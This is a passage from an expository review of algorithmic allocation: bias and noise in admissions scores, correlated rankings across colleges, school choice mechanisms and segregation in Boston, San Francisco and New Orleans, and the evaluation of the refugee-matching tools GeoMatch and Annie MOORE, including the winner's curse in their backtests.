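| Highest estimates, corrected for noise | 89% | 84.1% | 93.8% |

The correction exactly reverses the groups' chances. At the selective school, members of A now need a score of 113 and members of B need 131.

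Very able members of B are less likely to get in than equally able members of A under both methods. If the selective school uses plain scores, an applicant with a true ability of 130 has a 98 per cent chance of a place if she belongs to A and a 73 per cent chance if she belongs to B. With the correction, the chances are almost 100 per cent and 48 per cent. A count of how many people from each group got in would not show this disadvantage, and in the top row of the table B even looks favoured.

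The procedure determines which result applies. The Specialized High Schools must follow the test mark, so they resemble the selector in Emelianov and colleagues' model. A residency director who distrusts good grades from an unfamiliar medical school behaves more like the school in Garg and colleagues' model. Requiring equal selection rates would also have different effects in the two cases. Emelianov and colleagues prove that it raises the average ability of those selected when the selector ignores group, but it can only lower that average at a school that already makes the best use of its information.

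Both models assume that the groups have equal average ability and that scores are not biased on average. In practice, noisier scores may well be biased too. If they are, a group with noisier scores could be under-represented even at a selective school that uses plain scores.

### When schools share the same opinion

If one school underrates an applicant, another may still rate her highly, provided it assesses her independently. In *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets*, Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025) study what happens when schools' assessments are more independent for one group of applicants than for another.

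Suppose applicants are split equally between groups A and B, and two colleges each have places for a quarter of all applicants. Half of each group prefers one college and half prefers the other, but everyone would rather attend either college than go without a place. Both groups are spread evenly over each college's ranking, so neither ranking is biased. The two colleges rank members of A independently of each other, but they rank members of B identically. If each college's cut-off excludes a share *P* of applicants, a member of A misses both with probability *P*² and a member of B with probability *P*. Half of all applicants must go without a place, so ½*P*² + ½*P* = ½, which gives *P* = 0.618.

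| Colleges' opinions of applicants | Gets first choice (either group) | A without a place | B without a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated for both groups | 29.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Unrelated for A, identical for B | 38.2% | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| Identical for both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, members of B are far more likely than members of A to end up without a place. The whole difference arises because almost a quarter of A gets into its second-choice college and nobody in B does. Neither college ranks B any lower than A, so an audit of each college separately would find nothing wrong.

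More applicants also get their first choice when the colleges agree more. If the cut-offs stayed the same, more applicants would pass both and fewer would pass at least one, so the colleges have to lower the cut-offs to fill their places.

Castera and colleagues prove that a group's risk of going without a place rises with the correlation of its own scores and falls with the correlation of other groups' scores. The proof assumes that there are too few places for everyone, that applicants prefer any college to none, and that preferences are unrelated to scores within each group. It also assumes that cut-offs fall as correlation rises, which always happens with two colleges, and with more if they are equally large and equally popular. In 38 of 324 simulated cases with three colleges, one cut-off rose slightly instead of falling.

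The advantaged group can be the one with more correlated scores. In Chile, 21.3 per cent of economically disadvantaged students had priority at a sibling's school in 2023, compared with 15.6 per cent of others. That priority usually applies at only one school, so it makes a student's standing vary more between schools. Noise has a similar effect. Suppose each college in the noisy-score example rescaled the marks so that both groups had the same distribution, and the errors were independent between colleges. The correlation between colleges would then be 0.85 for A and 0.36 for B, and members of B would be more likely than members of A to get in somewhere.

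Kumar and Vishnoi model bias together with correlation between institutions' opinions of applicants. In their main model, groups A and B are the same size, two institutions have equal capacity, and everyone prefers the same institution. Both institutions multiply B's scores by β, and the correlation between their opinions is the same for both groups. In their example, each institution has room for 10 per cent of all applicants and β is 0.85. B's chance of a place is then 0.33 of A's if the institutions share some of their criteria, and 0.51 if their criteria are identical.

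A shared evaluation can improve B's relative chance, even though it repeats the same bias, because places are scarce. If the institutions use unrelated criteria, each takes the top of its own list, where bias does most harm, and B's relative chance is only 0.22. If they use the same list, the less popular institution starts where the other stopped and reaches further down, where more members of B are ranked. Kumar and Vishnoi prove that B's relative chance never falls as correlation rises, provided that the institutions together have room for fewer than half of all applicants and the bias is mild enough for the preferred one to admit some of B.

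The two papers are consistent, because Castera and colleagues raise the correlation for one group while Kumar and Vishnoi raise it for both. Neither result shows that a shared scoring system is safe. Kumar and Vishnoi hold the bias fixed, but a school that adopts a shared system also adopts its bias. In their example, a shared system that understated B's ability by 28 per cent would leave B no better off than two unrelated systems that understated it by 15 per cent.

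*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares large markets in which every school uses the same algorithm with those in which schools evaluate applicants independently. The shared algorithm gives more applicants their first choice, but under certain conditions on the noise, schools end up with applicants they value less. Independent errors tend to cancel out across many schools, while a shared error affects an applicant at every school, as a misread grade in Cortex can. But a shared algorithm is less sensitive to differences in how many applications people submit. With independent evaluations, each extra application is another chance of an error in the applicant's favour, which benefits those who can send many.

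### Do admission scores understate later performance?

The models with a bias factor assume that scores understate what disadvantaged applicants can do. One reason to think so is unequal access to test preparation. Garg and colleagues cite research in which 8 per cent of lower-income American students used a test preparation service, compared with 78 per cent of high-income students. One way to check the assumption is to compare how people from different groups with the same score perform later. The score under-predicted the disadvantaged students' performance if they do better than the others, and over-predicted it if they do worse.

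Cleary's 1968 definition of test bias relies on this comparison. According to *Predictive validities* (2009), a paper hostile to mental testing, tests judged by this definition favour minorities, if they are biased at all, because they over-predict their later performance. The paper calls this conclusion absurd and argues for a definition from Cole (1973), which in effect compares the groups' false negative rates. By Cole's definition, tests are biased against minorities.

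Both findings can be true of the same test. In this invented case, a college admits everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60, of whom 48 succeed (80%) | 20, of whom 15 succeed (75%) |
| Low score | 40, of whom 16 would succeed (40%) | 80, of whom 28 would succeed (35%) |
| Share of potential successes that the college admits | 48 of 64 (75%) | 15 of 43 (35%) |

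Members of B do slightly worse than members of A with the same score, so the test over-predicts for B. Yet the college turns away 65 per cent of the members of B who would have succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of those in A. Cole's comparison reveals a real loss but doesn't show that anyone's score was too low.

Over-prediction is awkward for the bias models, though less decisive than it looks. Because every test is somewhat unreliable, the best forecast of a student's performance gives some weight to her group's average. Suppose that weight is 0.36, that B's later performance averages 10 points below A's, and that the test understates B by *d* points. At the same score, B will then do worse than A by

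0.36 × 10 − 0.64*d*

points on average. This is positive for any *d* below about 5.6, so a test could understate B by five points and still over-predict.

Faenza and colleagues can't use that defence if potential means later performance. They assume the groups have equal potential, which makes the first term zero, so any understatement should appear as under-prediction. They could reply that disadvantages such as poor earlier teaching lower later grades as well as test marks, so grades don't reveal potential either. This is plausible, but the case for vouchers then depends on evidence that tutoring works, because the gap in marks can't establish it. The New York data contain marks, preferences and disadvantaged status, but no later grades, so they can't settle the matter.

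Researchers and universities also disagree about how well test scores predict performance. Garg and colleagues quote a University of California task force, which reported in 2020 that scores predict performance better for under-represented groups than for others. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought back its test requirement in 2022, partly because scores helped it identify well-prepared disadvantaged applicants. By contrast, Rothstein (2004) found that the SAT, the main American admissions test, correlates with social background and adds little predictive power. Crouse and Trusheim (1988), whom *Predictive validities* cites, concluded that considering the SAT alongside an applicant's school rank mainly leads colleges to reject more black applicants.

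Scores can predict well and still be biased in either direction. If every member of a group lost 50 points, the scores would still rank them correctly against each other. The California finding is therefore relevant to the noise models but not to the bias factor. If a test provides the most reliable information about students from little-known schools, dropping it makes the able students among them harder to identify. In Garg and colleagues' model, dropping the test makes the intake more diverse only if the share of disadvantaged students with access to the test is below a certain level.

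That share may be low. Garg and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hyman, which found that for every ten poor students who scored as ready for college on the SAT or ACT, another five would have scored as ready but took neither test. Comparisons of scores with later grades leave these students out.

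## School choice rules, family preferences and segregation

A school allocation system can send poor and minority children to worse schools even if it orders applicants by siblings, address and lottery number, with no measure of ability that could underrate them. The outcome depends on which schools families list, which applicants the district gives priority, and where the good schools are. In some cities the algorithm itself once made matters worse by penalising parents who ranked schools honestly.

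### The Boston mechanism

Until 2005 Boston assigned school places using a procedure now known as the Boston mechanism. Unlike in deferred acceptance, every acceptance is final. Each school starts with the children who ranked it first and admits them in priority order until it is full. Schools with places left then consider the remaining children who ranked them second.

Suppose Dara, Eli and Fay apply to three schools with one place each.

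- Dara and Eli both list Hill, Lake, Mill. Fay lists Lake, Hill, Mill.
- Hill's priority order is Eli, Dara, Fay. Lake's is Dara, Fay, Eli.

Under the Boston mechanism, Hill admits Eli in the first round and Lake admits Fay. Dara then applies to Lake, where she has the highest priority, but the place is already taken. She ends up at Mill, her last choice. If her parents had pretended that Lake was their favourite, she would have got in.

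Under deferred acceptance, Lake holds Fay's place only provisionally. When Hill rejects Dara, she applies to Lake, which accepts her and rejects Fay. Fay then applies to Hill, which rejects her, and she goes to Mill. Dara's parents lose nothing by listing Hill first, because a rejection there doesn't lower her position at Lake. Fay does worse than before, but she got into Lake only because Dara's parents either didn't know the trick or refused to use it.

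This protection weakens if a district limits how many schools families can list. New Orleans let families list up to eight in 2018. A child who lists eight popular schools may be rejected by all of them, so a cautious parent includes one that is easy to get into. Boston had no such limit by 2010 (Laverde, 2021, *Unequal Assignments to Public School and the Limits of School Choice*).

Parents also have to know that they can safely rank schools in their true order of preference. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) describes a San Francisco parent who said that some people advised listing as many schools as possible and others only two. Under deferred acceptance, a shorter list never improves a child's chances at the schools that remain on it, and it removes fallbacks.

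San Francisco used a different algorithm until 2018, a variant of top trading cycles, which lets a child with priority at school A who prefers B swap with a child who has priority at B and prefers A. Robertson and colleagues say parents could not manipulate the system. But Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, who worked with the district, say in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* (2022) that its version could be manipulated, so some of the parents' suspicion may have been justified. The district switched to deferred acceptance in 2019.

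### San Francisco's priority for disadvantaged neighbourhoods

From 2011, San Francisco families could list any elementary school in the city, which the district hoped would reduce racial isolation. Siblings of current pupils had the highest priority, followed by children from the 20% of census tracts with the lowest test scores, and then children from the school's own attendance area. A lottery decided between children with the same priority.

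Robertson and colleagues studied how this worked by interviewing 13 parents, reading 12 Reddit threads and analysing 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. Measured by satisfied preferences, the system heavily favoured children from low-scoring tracts, 96 per cent of whom got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of other children.

Yet they enrolled in schools where, on average, 45.0 per cent of third graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57.2 per cent at other children's schools. Schools in the low-scoring tracts averaged 31.6 per cent, so the average for the schools these children attended was about halfway between those two figures. Some would probably have left their neighbourhood without the priority, so it may explain only part of the difference between their schools and those in their neighbourhoods.

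The priority also missed many children. Legal restrictions kept the district from using most characteristics of individual pupils, so it used address as a proxy for disadvantage. Only 53 per cent of Black applicants lived in an eligible tract. Allman and colleagues add that in gentrifying areas the priority may go to families it was not meant for.

Families differed greatly in how many programmes they listed. In 2018–19, white applicants listed 15.9 on average, Asian applicants 7.3, Latino applicants 6.1 and Black applicants 3.4. These differences are better evidence of unequal time and information than of strategic behaviour, because the system is designed for long, honest lists. Robertson and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in 2017, suggest instead that strategic behaviour is more common among privileged families. Families who were almost sure of their first choice had little reason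 to write a long list, but Allman and colleagues found that the differences remained after accounting for the neighbourhood priority. A short list can disadvantage a child without that priority, because if every school on it is full, the district sends her to the nearest school with room.

The interviews help explain why lists might be short. One parent said "it's like a full time job doing all the school tours". Another, who had a child with special needs and no car, was offered a school three blocks uphill. But most interviewees were fairly well off. Every household that answered the demographic survey included someone with a degree, and none of the respondents was Black. Parents with less time or less English presumably found the process harder, but these interviews can't show how much.

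In December 2018 the school board concluded that segregation had increased under the system and voted to replace it. By then, many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods. Families of different races and incomes tended to list different schools, and an algorithm that assigns children to the schools their families list will reproduce that pattern.

### Testing new rules on old applications

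Allman and colleagues simulated several replacements. They fitted a model to earlier lists to predict how families would rank schools under new rules. They then ran deferred acceptance for 4,772 kindergarten applicants with each of 100 sets of lottery numbers. In the table, "new priorities" means children from the most disadvantaged blocks came first. A high-poverty school is one where the share of pupils qualifying for free or cheaper lunches is well above the district average.

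| | Actual result, 2018–19 | Citywide choice, new priorities | Nine zones, new priorities | Nine zones, new priorities and reserved places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children in high-poverty schools | 29% | 11% | 24% | 11% |
| Average distance to school | 1.39 miles | 1.91 miles | 1.35 miles | 1.29 miles |
| Children who got one of their top three choices | 80% | 74% | 64% | 59% |

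All three simulations used the same algorithm, so their results differ because of the rules the district set. Zones alone did little to reduce segregation, because families within a mixed zone still chose different schools. Strong citywide priorities reduced segregation much more, but the average child travelled about half a mile further. Zones with reserved places reduced both segregation and travel, but many more children did not get into their favourite schools.

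These predictions leave out families who would rather quit than accept a disappointing place. Nearly 20 per cent of families who took part in San Francisco's process already ended up choosing private or charter schools.

The board adopted zones in December 2020, but the district never introduced them. It delayed the plan first because of the pandemic and then because of a push, later shelved, to close schools, according to The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again*.

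On 13 October 2026 the board changed direction and voted 5–2 for a system based on neighbourhood schools, although parents had shown more support for an alternative that kept more choice (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). Every family would have a guaranteed place near home and could still apply to citywide programmes, such as language immersion. The district says a child's school "should not come down to luck" (SFUSD, 2026). The board's final vote is due in April 2027, and the system would start in the 2028–29 school year. A journal published the final version of the simulations at almost the same time as the October vote (Roth, 2026, *School choice in San Francisco*). According to the paper's abstract, no policy is best on every measure.

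The simulations give little reason to expect that the new plan will reduce segregation. Allman and colleagues dropped a similar idea, automatic assignment to the neighbourhood school with an option to apply elsewhere, because early tests showed no improvement in diversity. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, which also used San Francisco data, dividing the city into 18 small zones did not improve on the existing system either.

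In Seattle, Han found that neighbourhood assignment did not increase racial segregation. Low-income renters had less choice of school, but lower housing costs made up for the loss.

A guaranteed local place would help a parent who has no car or no time for tours, but it is less valuable where the local school is poor. In 2017 about three-quarters of the children who had the neighbourhood priority enrolled outside the low-scoring tracts. Under the new plan, the citywide programmes might be their only way to do so. The district has promised to invest first in the neighbourhoods it has served worst. *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that many families doubt this will work.

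### Boston's home-based plan

Boston had already tried to give families good schools close to home by adopting its home-based plan in 2014. Before then, the city had three zones, and a child could apply to any school in her zone or within a mile of her home. The plan replaced the zones with a list of schools for each address. Boston sorted its schools into tiers by quality, and software added schools to each list until it had a minimum number from the upper tiers.

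O'Brien, Hill and Contreras (2018), in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy*, examined the results for kindergarten and sixth grade. Journeys to school became shorter, with the longest quarter of kindergarten journeys shortened by half a mile. But the neighbourhoods in the southern core of the city, where most residents are Black or disadvantaged, had very few top-tier schools nearby. Children there had fewer such schools on their lists, faced more competition for places and were less likely to attend one.

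Roxbury, Mattapan and Dorchester had one-third as much practical access to top-tier schools as areas such as Back Bay and Beacon Hill, according to DotNews' *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students*. *80 percent of kids in Boston's affluent areas* (2018) reports that Black pupils travelled nearly two miles on average to reach a high-quality school, almost twice as far as white and Asian pupils. If second-tier schools also count as high quality, the disparities are smaller for kindergarten but still large for sixth grade.

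The plan guaranteed a number of schools but not a number of places. Suppose children in two neighbourhoods each have a different pair of top-tier schools on their lists, and each pair has 100 places. If 100 children live in the first neighbourhood and 400 in the second, the first has a place for every child and the second has one for every four. O'Brien and colleagues found that such differences reduced access most for Black pupils and, to a lesser extent, for Latino pupils. They recommend an algorithm that accounts for competition for places.

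Boston also made a mistake in the lists it gave sixth graders. The software built each list from schools that had kindergartens and then deleted those without a sixth grade, which left families in a few neighbourhoods with fewer top-tier schools than the policy had promised.

The inequalities existed before the plan, which neither caused nor reduced them. The plan did make schools slightly less mixed. White and Asian pupils became more concentrated in a few schools, which were more often good ones, while children from mostly minority neighbourhoods remained scattered across many. O'Brien and colleagues call the trend potentially troubling but not alarming in size. They mainly conclude that no assignment system can offer every child a good school nearby when some children live far from the good schools.

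### Academic screens in New York

At New York's screened high school programmes, a child's priority depends on her academic record. Under rules the city announced in 2022, most of these programmes first hold a lottery among pupils who averaged at least 90 in seventh grade and were in the top 15 per cent of either their own school or the city. Counting a pupil's rank within her own school helps the best pupils at weak schools, unless their teachers mark so strictly that nobody averages 90.

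The single admission test for New York City's Specialized High Schools has an extreme disparate impact. In 2019 Stuyvesant offered seven of its 895 places to Black pupils, who made up about a quarter of the city's pupils. That count doesn't show how much of the gap came from the test, from earlier schooling or from who applied.

Screening may also influence which schools parents want. Laverde cites research on New York by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues (2020), who found that parents preferred schools with high-achieving pupils. After accounting for this preference, they found that parents' choices were unrelated to how effective a school was. A school that admits only pupils with high marks could therefore stay popular even if its teaching were ordinary, and its popularity would let it keep selecting such pupils.

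### Are the rules to blame?

Some researchers think that unequal outcomes come from the matching algorithm's inputs rather than the algorithm itself, so the remedy must lie elsewhere. Laverde's study of Boston pre-kindergarten applicants from 2010 to 2013 provides the best evidence for this. At the time, the city still had three zones and gave priority to children who lived within a mile of a school. White children went to higher-achieving schools than Black and Hispanic children, and the gap was at least as large as it would have been if the city had assigned children by distance alone.

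Laverde used families' lists to estimate how much they valued a short journey and each school's other qualities, then reran the assignment, changing one thing at a time.

- Giving a Black or Hispanic child the home address of a randomly chosen white child reduced the gap by about half.
- Giving Black children the preferences of white families, without moving them, accounted for 32 per cent of their gap. For Hispanic children the figure was 17 per cent.
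- Removing the priority for nearby children and the limits on which schools a family could list made no difference.

The last result is less general than it sounds, because Boston's priority was too weak for its removal to change much. It applied to only half of each school's places, and Laverde cites research showing that it had little effect because of the order in which schools filled the two halves. Laverde also did not test what would happen if disadvantaged children had priority at high-achieving schools.

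Priorities had more effect in New Orleans. *Setting Priorities in School Choice Enrollment Systems* (Valant and Walker, 2023) compared kindergarten applicants who had listed the same school first for 2018–19. Black applicants were 9 percentage points less likely than white applicants to get in, and poor applicants were 6 points less likely than others. The algorithm did not consider race, and the gap arose from priorities, such as living in the school's zone, that better-off applicants were more likely to have. In grades that few pupils enter, where the city gave priority to children whose schools were closing, Black and low-income applicants did better than others.

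*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) takes the argument beyond priorities to the goal of satisfying as many preferences as possible, which is itself a judgement about what counts as a good result. Even if every child in San Francisco got their first choice, the schools would remain heavily segregated. Parents also can't use a ranked list to ask for something that isn't on offer. For example, a council of African American parents in the city wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they couldn't request by ranking the existing schools.

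The San Francisco simulations and research in Oakland both support treating the inputs as part of the design. *School Choice and Segregation* (Rothstein, Umosen and Walters, 2026) simulates giving low-income children in Oakland priority at schools that mostly serve richer families. It finds that this could greatly reduce segregation without reducing the share of pupils offered a school they preferred. It also accounts for families who leave the district after a disappointing offer, and predicts that few more would leave. Such results can influence policy. In 2014 San Francisco considered putting local children ahead of those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but dropped the idea after a Stanford student's simulations showed that it would hinder equal access.

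Priorities can't close the whole racial gap in placements at highly rated schools, however, because they help a child only at schools her family lists. When Valant and Walker converted the state's school ratings to a scale from 0 to 4, White applicants' first choices averaged 1.11 points higher than Black applicants', so a large part of the gap existed before the algorithm ran. Valant and Walker conclude that new priorities and extra places could remove Black applicants' disadvantage in admissions but would probably not give both groups an equal share of the highly rated schools.

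Changing what families list requires better transport, better information or better schools nearby. Valant and Walker cite several experiments in which information affected the schools that families requested and the places they got. In one, Hastings and Weinstein (2008) gave lower-income parents the test scores of the schools they could choose, and significantly more of them chose higher-scoring schools. Parents who had such schools nearby responded more strongly.

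Publicising test scores is risky. The scores reflect a school's intake as well as its teaching, and Robertson and colleagues warn that parents who rely on them may make more segregated choices. To detect this effect, an experiment would need to measure how the mix of pupils changed at the schools that families left, as well as count moves to higher-scoring schools.

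## Placing refugees by predicted employment: method and measured effect

Refugee placement tools use predicted employment instead of families' lists. Officials have used two of them to place real cases: GeoMatch, from Stanford University and ETH Zurich, and Annie MOORE, which researchers built with the American agency HIAS. Until 2026, every published estimate of their benefit came from past records. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) then reported the first randomised trial in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. The trial found a gain in employment, but a much smaller one than the early estimates had suggested.

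### From past records to a recommendation

*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) first proposed the method that GeoMatch follows. The software trains a separate model for each location on the records of people who went there, then runs each new arrival's details through every model.

Separate models can find combinations of people and places that work well. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons (regions) than in German-speaking ones. When every location takes a fixed number of people, only such combinations can raise total employment. If every refugee's chance of employment were 10 percentage points higher in Geneva than in Zurich, moving one refugee to Geneva would mean moving another to Zurich, and the total would stay the same.

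Annie MOORE uses simpler models. Ahani and colleagues trained one regression for free cases and another for refugees with relatives in the country, whose existing support network changes how they find work. The models use about 20 characteristics and, like GRADE, penalise large weights.

Families stay together, so the software must combine its predictions for the adults into one score. Suppose a couple's chances of work are 40 and 30 per cent in Eastport, and 60 and 5 per cent in Westport.

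| Family score | Eastport | Westport |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of them works | 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% | 1 − 0.4 × 0.95 = 62% |
| Expected number in work | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Average chance of work | 35% | 32.5% |

The 2018 paper preferred the first score, which favours Westport. That score assumes that one partner's chance of work doesn't depend on the other's, which is doubtful if they share childcare or if one can recommend the other to an employer. Annie MOORE uses the second score. The Swiss trial predicted the share of months each adult would be in work and, at the migration authority's request, averaged it across the family. A total and an average always rank places in the same order for a single family, but a total gives more weight to families with more working adults when the software compares families.

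The software then looks for the assignment with the greatest total benefit within each location's capacity and any other limits that officials set. In Switzerland, a legal formula divides asylum cases among the cantons roughly by population, so Zurich takes 179 of every 1,000 and Appenzell Innerrhoden takes two. A second rule spreads several nationalities across the cantons in the same proportions. GeoMatch could therefore influence which Afghans went to a canton where Afghans did well, but not how many.

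The predictions are reliable only if the data include whatever guided past placements. If officers had sent the most determined people to Denver, and the records did not mention determination, the Denver model would attribute the effect of their determination to the city. Bansak and colleagues argue that this risk is small in both countries they studied. Swiss officials placed people at random within the quotas, and American officers assigned refugees without interviewing them, using characteristics that are also in the data.

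An official makes the final decision. According to *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (2021), the designers of Annie MOORE intended HIAS staff to be able to overrule it. Staff can drag a family's tile to another affiliate, and the software then shows the family's predicted employment there, with a warning if, for example, the affiliate can't support the family's language. Swiss officers see one recommended canton, which they can accept or override.

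### Placing one family before the next arrives

Total-benefit assignment is straightforward when the program knows about everyone it has to place, but cases arrive throughout the year, and officials must place each one without knowing who will come next. Sending each family to the best location that still has room fills the most promising towns early, partly with families who would have done almost as well elsewhere.

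GeoMatch uses a minimum-discord rule, which Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson describe in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*.

1. When a case arrives, the program draws past cases at random to stand in for everyone still to come that year.
2. It finds the best assignment of today's case and the imagined cases to the remaining places, and records where today's case went.
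3. It repeats this with new draws, ten times in Bansak and Paulson's test.
4. It recommends the location it recorded most often.

Suppose City and Valley each have one place left and one more refugee will arrive after today's. Today's refugee has a 0.50 chance of finding work in City and 0.45 in Valley. In seven of ten simulated futures, the next refugee has a 0.60 chance in City but only 0.20 in Valley. Sending today's refugee to Valley then gives 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05 expected jobs, compared with 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 for sending them to City. In the other three futures, the next refugee has a 0.40 chance in either place, so today's refugee should go to City. Because Valley is the better choice in seven of the ten futures, today's refugee goes there.

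The rule counts how often a location is best but ignores the size of its advantage. If only four of the ten futures had favoured Valley, the program would have chosen City, even though Valley would have given more expected jobs on average (0.93 against 0.82). This is because City's advantage is only 0.05 in the futures that favour it, while Valley's is 0.35 in the others. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge this limitation, and chose the rule partly because it is easy to explain.

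In a test on 1,175 free cases that an American agency placed in 2016, the rule achieved 95 per cent of the predicted employment that a planner with perfect foresight could have achieved. Sending each case to its best open location achieved 81 per cent, the agency's actual placements achieved 69 per cent, and random placement achieved 67 per cent.

Annie MOORE originally placed each weekly batch of refugees without considering later arrivals. Since Ahani and colleagues redesigned it, the program has subtracted an amount from each family's score for a place, based on how much predicted employment later cases would lose if someone took that place now. If the deduction is 0.30 for a place in City and zero for one in Valley, a refugee who starts with scores of 0.50 in City and 0.45 in Valley ends up with 0.20 and 0.45.

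Both methods depend on a forecast of who will come. When Bansak and Paulson shuffled the 2016 arrival dates, so that similar people no longer arrived in clusters, their rule's result rose from 95 to 99.5 per cent. Bansak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement*, found that the share of cases with ties to one affiliate rose by 55 per cent between 2014 and 2015. A program that simulated arrivals from 2014 data would have reserved too few places for these cases. Their proposed method learns from the current year's arrivals instead.

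The number of arrivals can be even harder to predict. In the 2018 fiscal year, after the first Trump administration had cut refugee admissions, HIAS received only 46 per cent of the refugees for whom it had initially arranged capacity. A program that relied on the announced number would have saved good places for people who never came. HIAS had predicted the drop in 2017, months before the official capacities changed. Annie MOORE therefore lets staff enter their own forecast.

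Maximising employment can also overload local offices. Under the minimum-discord rule, the average location in the 2016 test was idle 18 per cent of the time and had a backlog of about 15 cases the rest. A modified rule that also counts waiting time cut it by 88 per cent and reduced predicted employment by only 2 per cent.

### Where officials have used the tools

HIAS began using Annie MOORE in 2017. Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration was the first government agency to adopt this kind of tool, and it placed cases with GeoMatch in a trial from January 2020 to June 2023. Bansak and colleagues also mention pilots of similar tools in the Netherlands, the United States and Canada. They don't report whether Switzerland has kept using GeoMatch since the trial. The US government suspended most refugee admissions in January 2025, so any placement tool there has had far fewer cases since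 then.

### What the backtests promised

In their 2018 paper, Bansak and colleagues tested the method on past arrivals in the United States and Switzerland. For the United States, they used records of 33,782 working-age refugees. They trained their models on those who had arrived before the third quarter of 2016, then reassigned 919 people who arrived in that quarter, keeping the number of cases at each location the same. Predicted employment after 90 days rose from 34 to 48 per cent, a relative gain of 41 per cent. For 888 people who arrived in Switzerland in 2013, predicted employment in the third year rose from 15 to 26 per cent, a relative gain of 73 per cent.

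Nobody knows how these refugees would have done in towns where they never lived, so the researchers evaluated the new placements with the same model predictions they had used to choose them. Ahani and colleagues also treat their predictions as the truth when they report that Annie MOORE achieves over 98 per cent of the best possible employment. That figure measures how well the program performs without information about who will arrive next, not how many more people would find jobs.

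### Why the highest predictions contain the most error

Suppose Yusuf and Leila each have a 30 per cent chance of finding work in either of two towns, and each town has one place. A model trained on limited data gets every chance wrong by 10 percentage points, up or down at random, and happens to produce these predictions.

| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yusuf | 40% | 20% |
| Leila | 20% | 40% |

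The program sends Yusuf to Town 1 and Leila to Town 2, where each still has a 30 per cent chance of employment. Their predictions average 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent under random placement, so a backtest would wrongly show that matching raises employment by a third. This happens because the program picks the entries that are too high, even though the model's errors cancel out across the whole table.

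The errors won't always fall this way, but across all 16 equally likely patterns the chosen assignment still has an average prediction of 33.75 per cent, an apparent gain of one-eighth that isn't real. More towns make the problem worse because the program has more errors to choose from. With ten towns and no limit on places, it would almost always find a town with a prediction of 40 per cent. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

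In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin tested how large the false gain could be in refugee placement. They invented a population that resembled the American data but gave refugee *i* in town *j* a chance of work equal to

½*X*(*i*) + ½*L*(*j*)

where *X* depends only on the refugee and *L* only on the town. If every town is full, the expected number of jobs is

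½ Σᵢ *X*(*i*) + ½ Σⱼ *s*(*j*)*L*(*j*)

where *s*(*j*) is the town's capacity. Neither sum depends on who goes where, so no assignment can do better than any other.

The researchers trained models on 33,000 of these invented refugees and used the models to place 1,000 more among 43 locations. The usual evaluation showed a false gain of about 60 per cent with the kind of model used in the 2018 paper, and smaller false gains with two other kinds.

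Choosing placements with one model and evaluating them with another, trained on different people, removes chance errors, but both models may share a systematic error. Suppose that nearly all past refugees went to Town B rather than Town A, and that education helps people equally in both. The data can't show whether education helps everywhere or only in B. A model that penalises large weights will split the benefit, treating half of it as general and half as specific to B. The program then sends educated people to B and others to A, and the model predicts a gain that doesn't exist. A second model trained in the same way will make the same mistake and appear to confirm the gain.

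Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions had used a model's predictions to measure those gains. Their simulation shows that gains as large as those in the refugee tools' backtests could have appeared even if the tools had no effect, but the researchers do not conclude that the tools are ineffective.

### The reply

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both refugee teams before publishing it. In May 2026 the GeoMatch team responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which re-estimates the American gains using methods that correct for the winner's curse.

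The simplest way to measure the gain is to look only at refugees whom officials happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and count how many found work. The method weights each person to represent others, so someone in a town that received 2 per cent of refugees counts 50 times, and someone in a town that received 10 per cent counts ten times. Because this method doesn't use the model's predictions to measure the gain, predictions that are too high can't inflate the estimate. But very few people contribute to it. If officials had placed 1,000 refugees at random among 40 towns of equal size, only about 25 would have gone where the algorithm would have sent them.

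A second method starts with the model's predictions for everybody and uses the same few people to correct them. If those few found work less often than the model predicted, the method lowers its estimate. A third method does the same but weights people by how often the actual and recommended placements matched at each location.

The table gives some of the results in percentage points of employment, with 95 per cent intervals. If an interval contains zero, the data are compatible with no gain.

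| Data and assignment | Model's own estimate | Weighting alone | Model corrected by weighting | Correction with local weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and placements | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) |
| 2016 arrivals, placed all together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| The same, with small locations merged | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |
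| 2016 arrivals, placed one by one | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.0 (1.0 to 15.0) |

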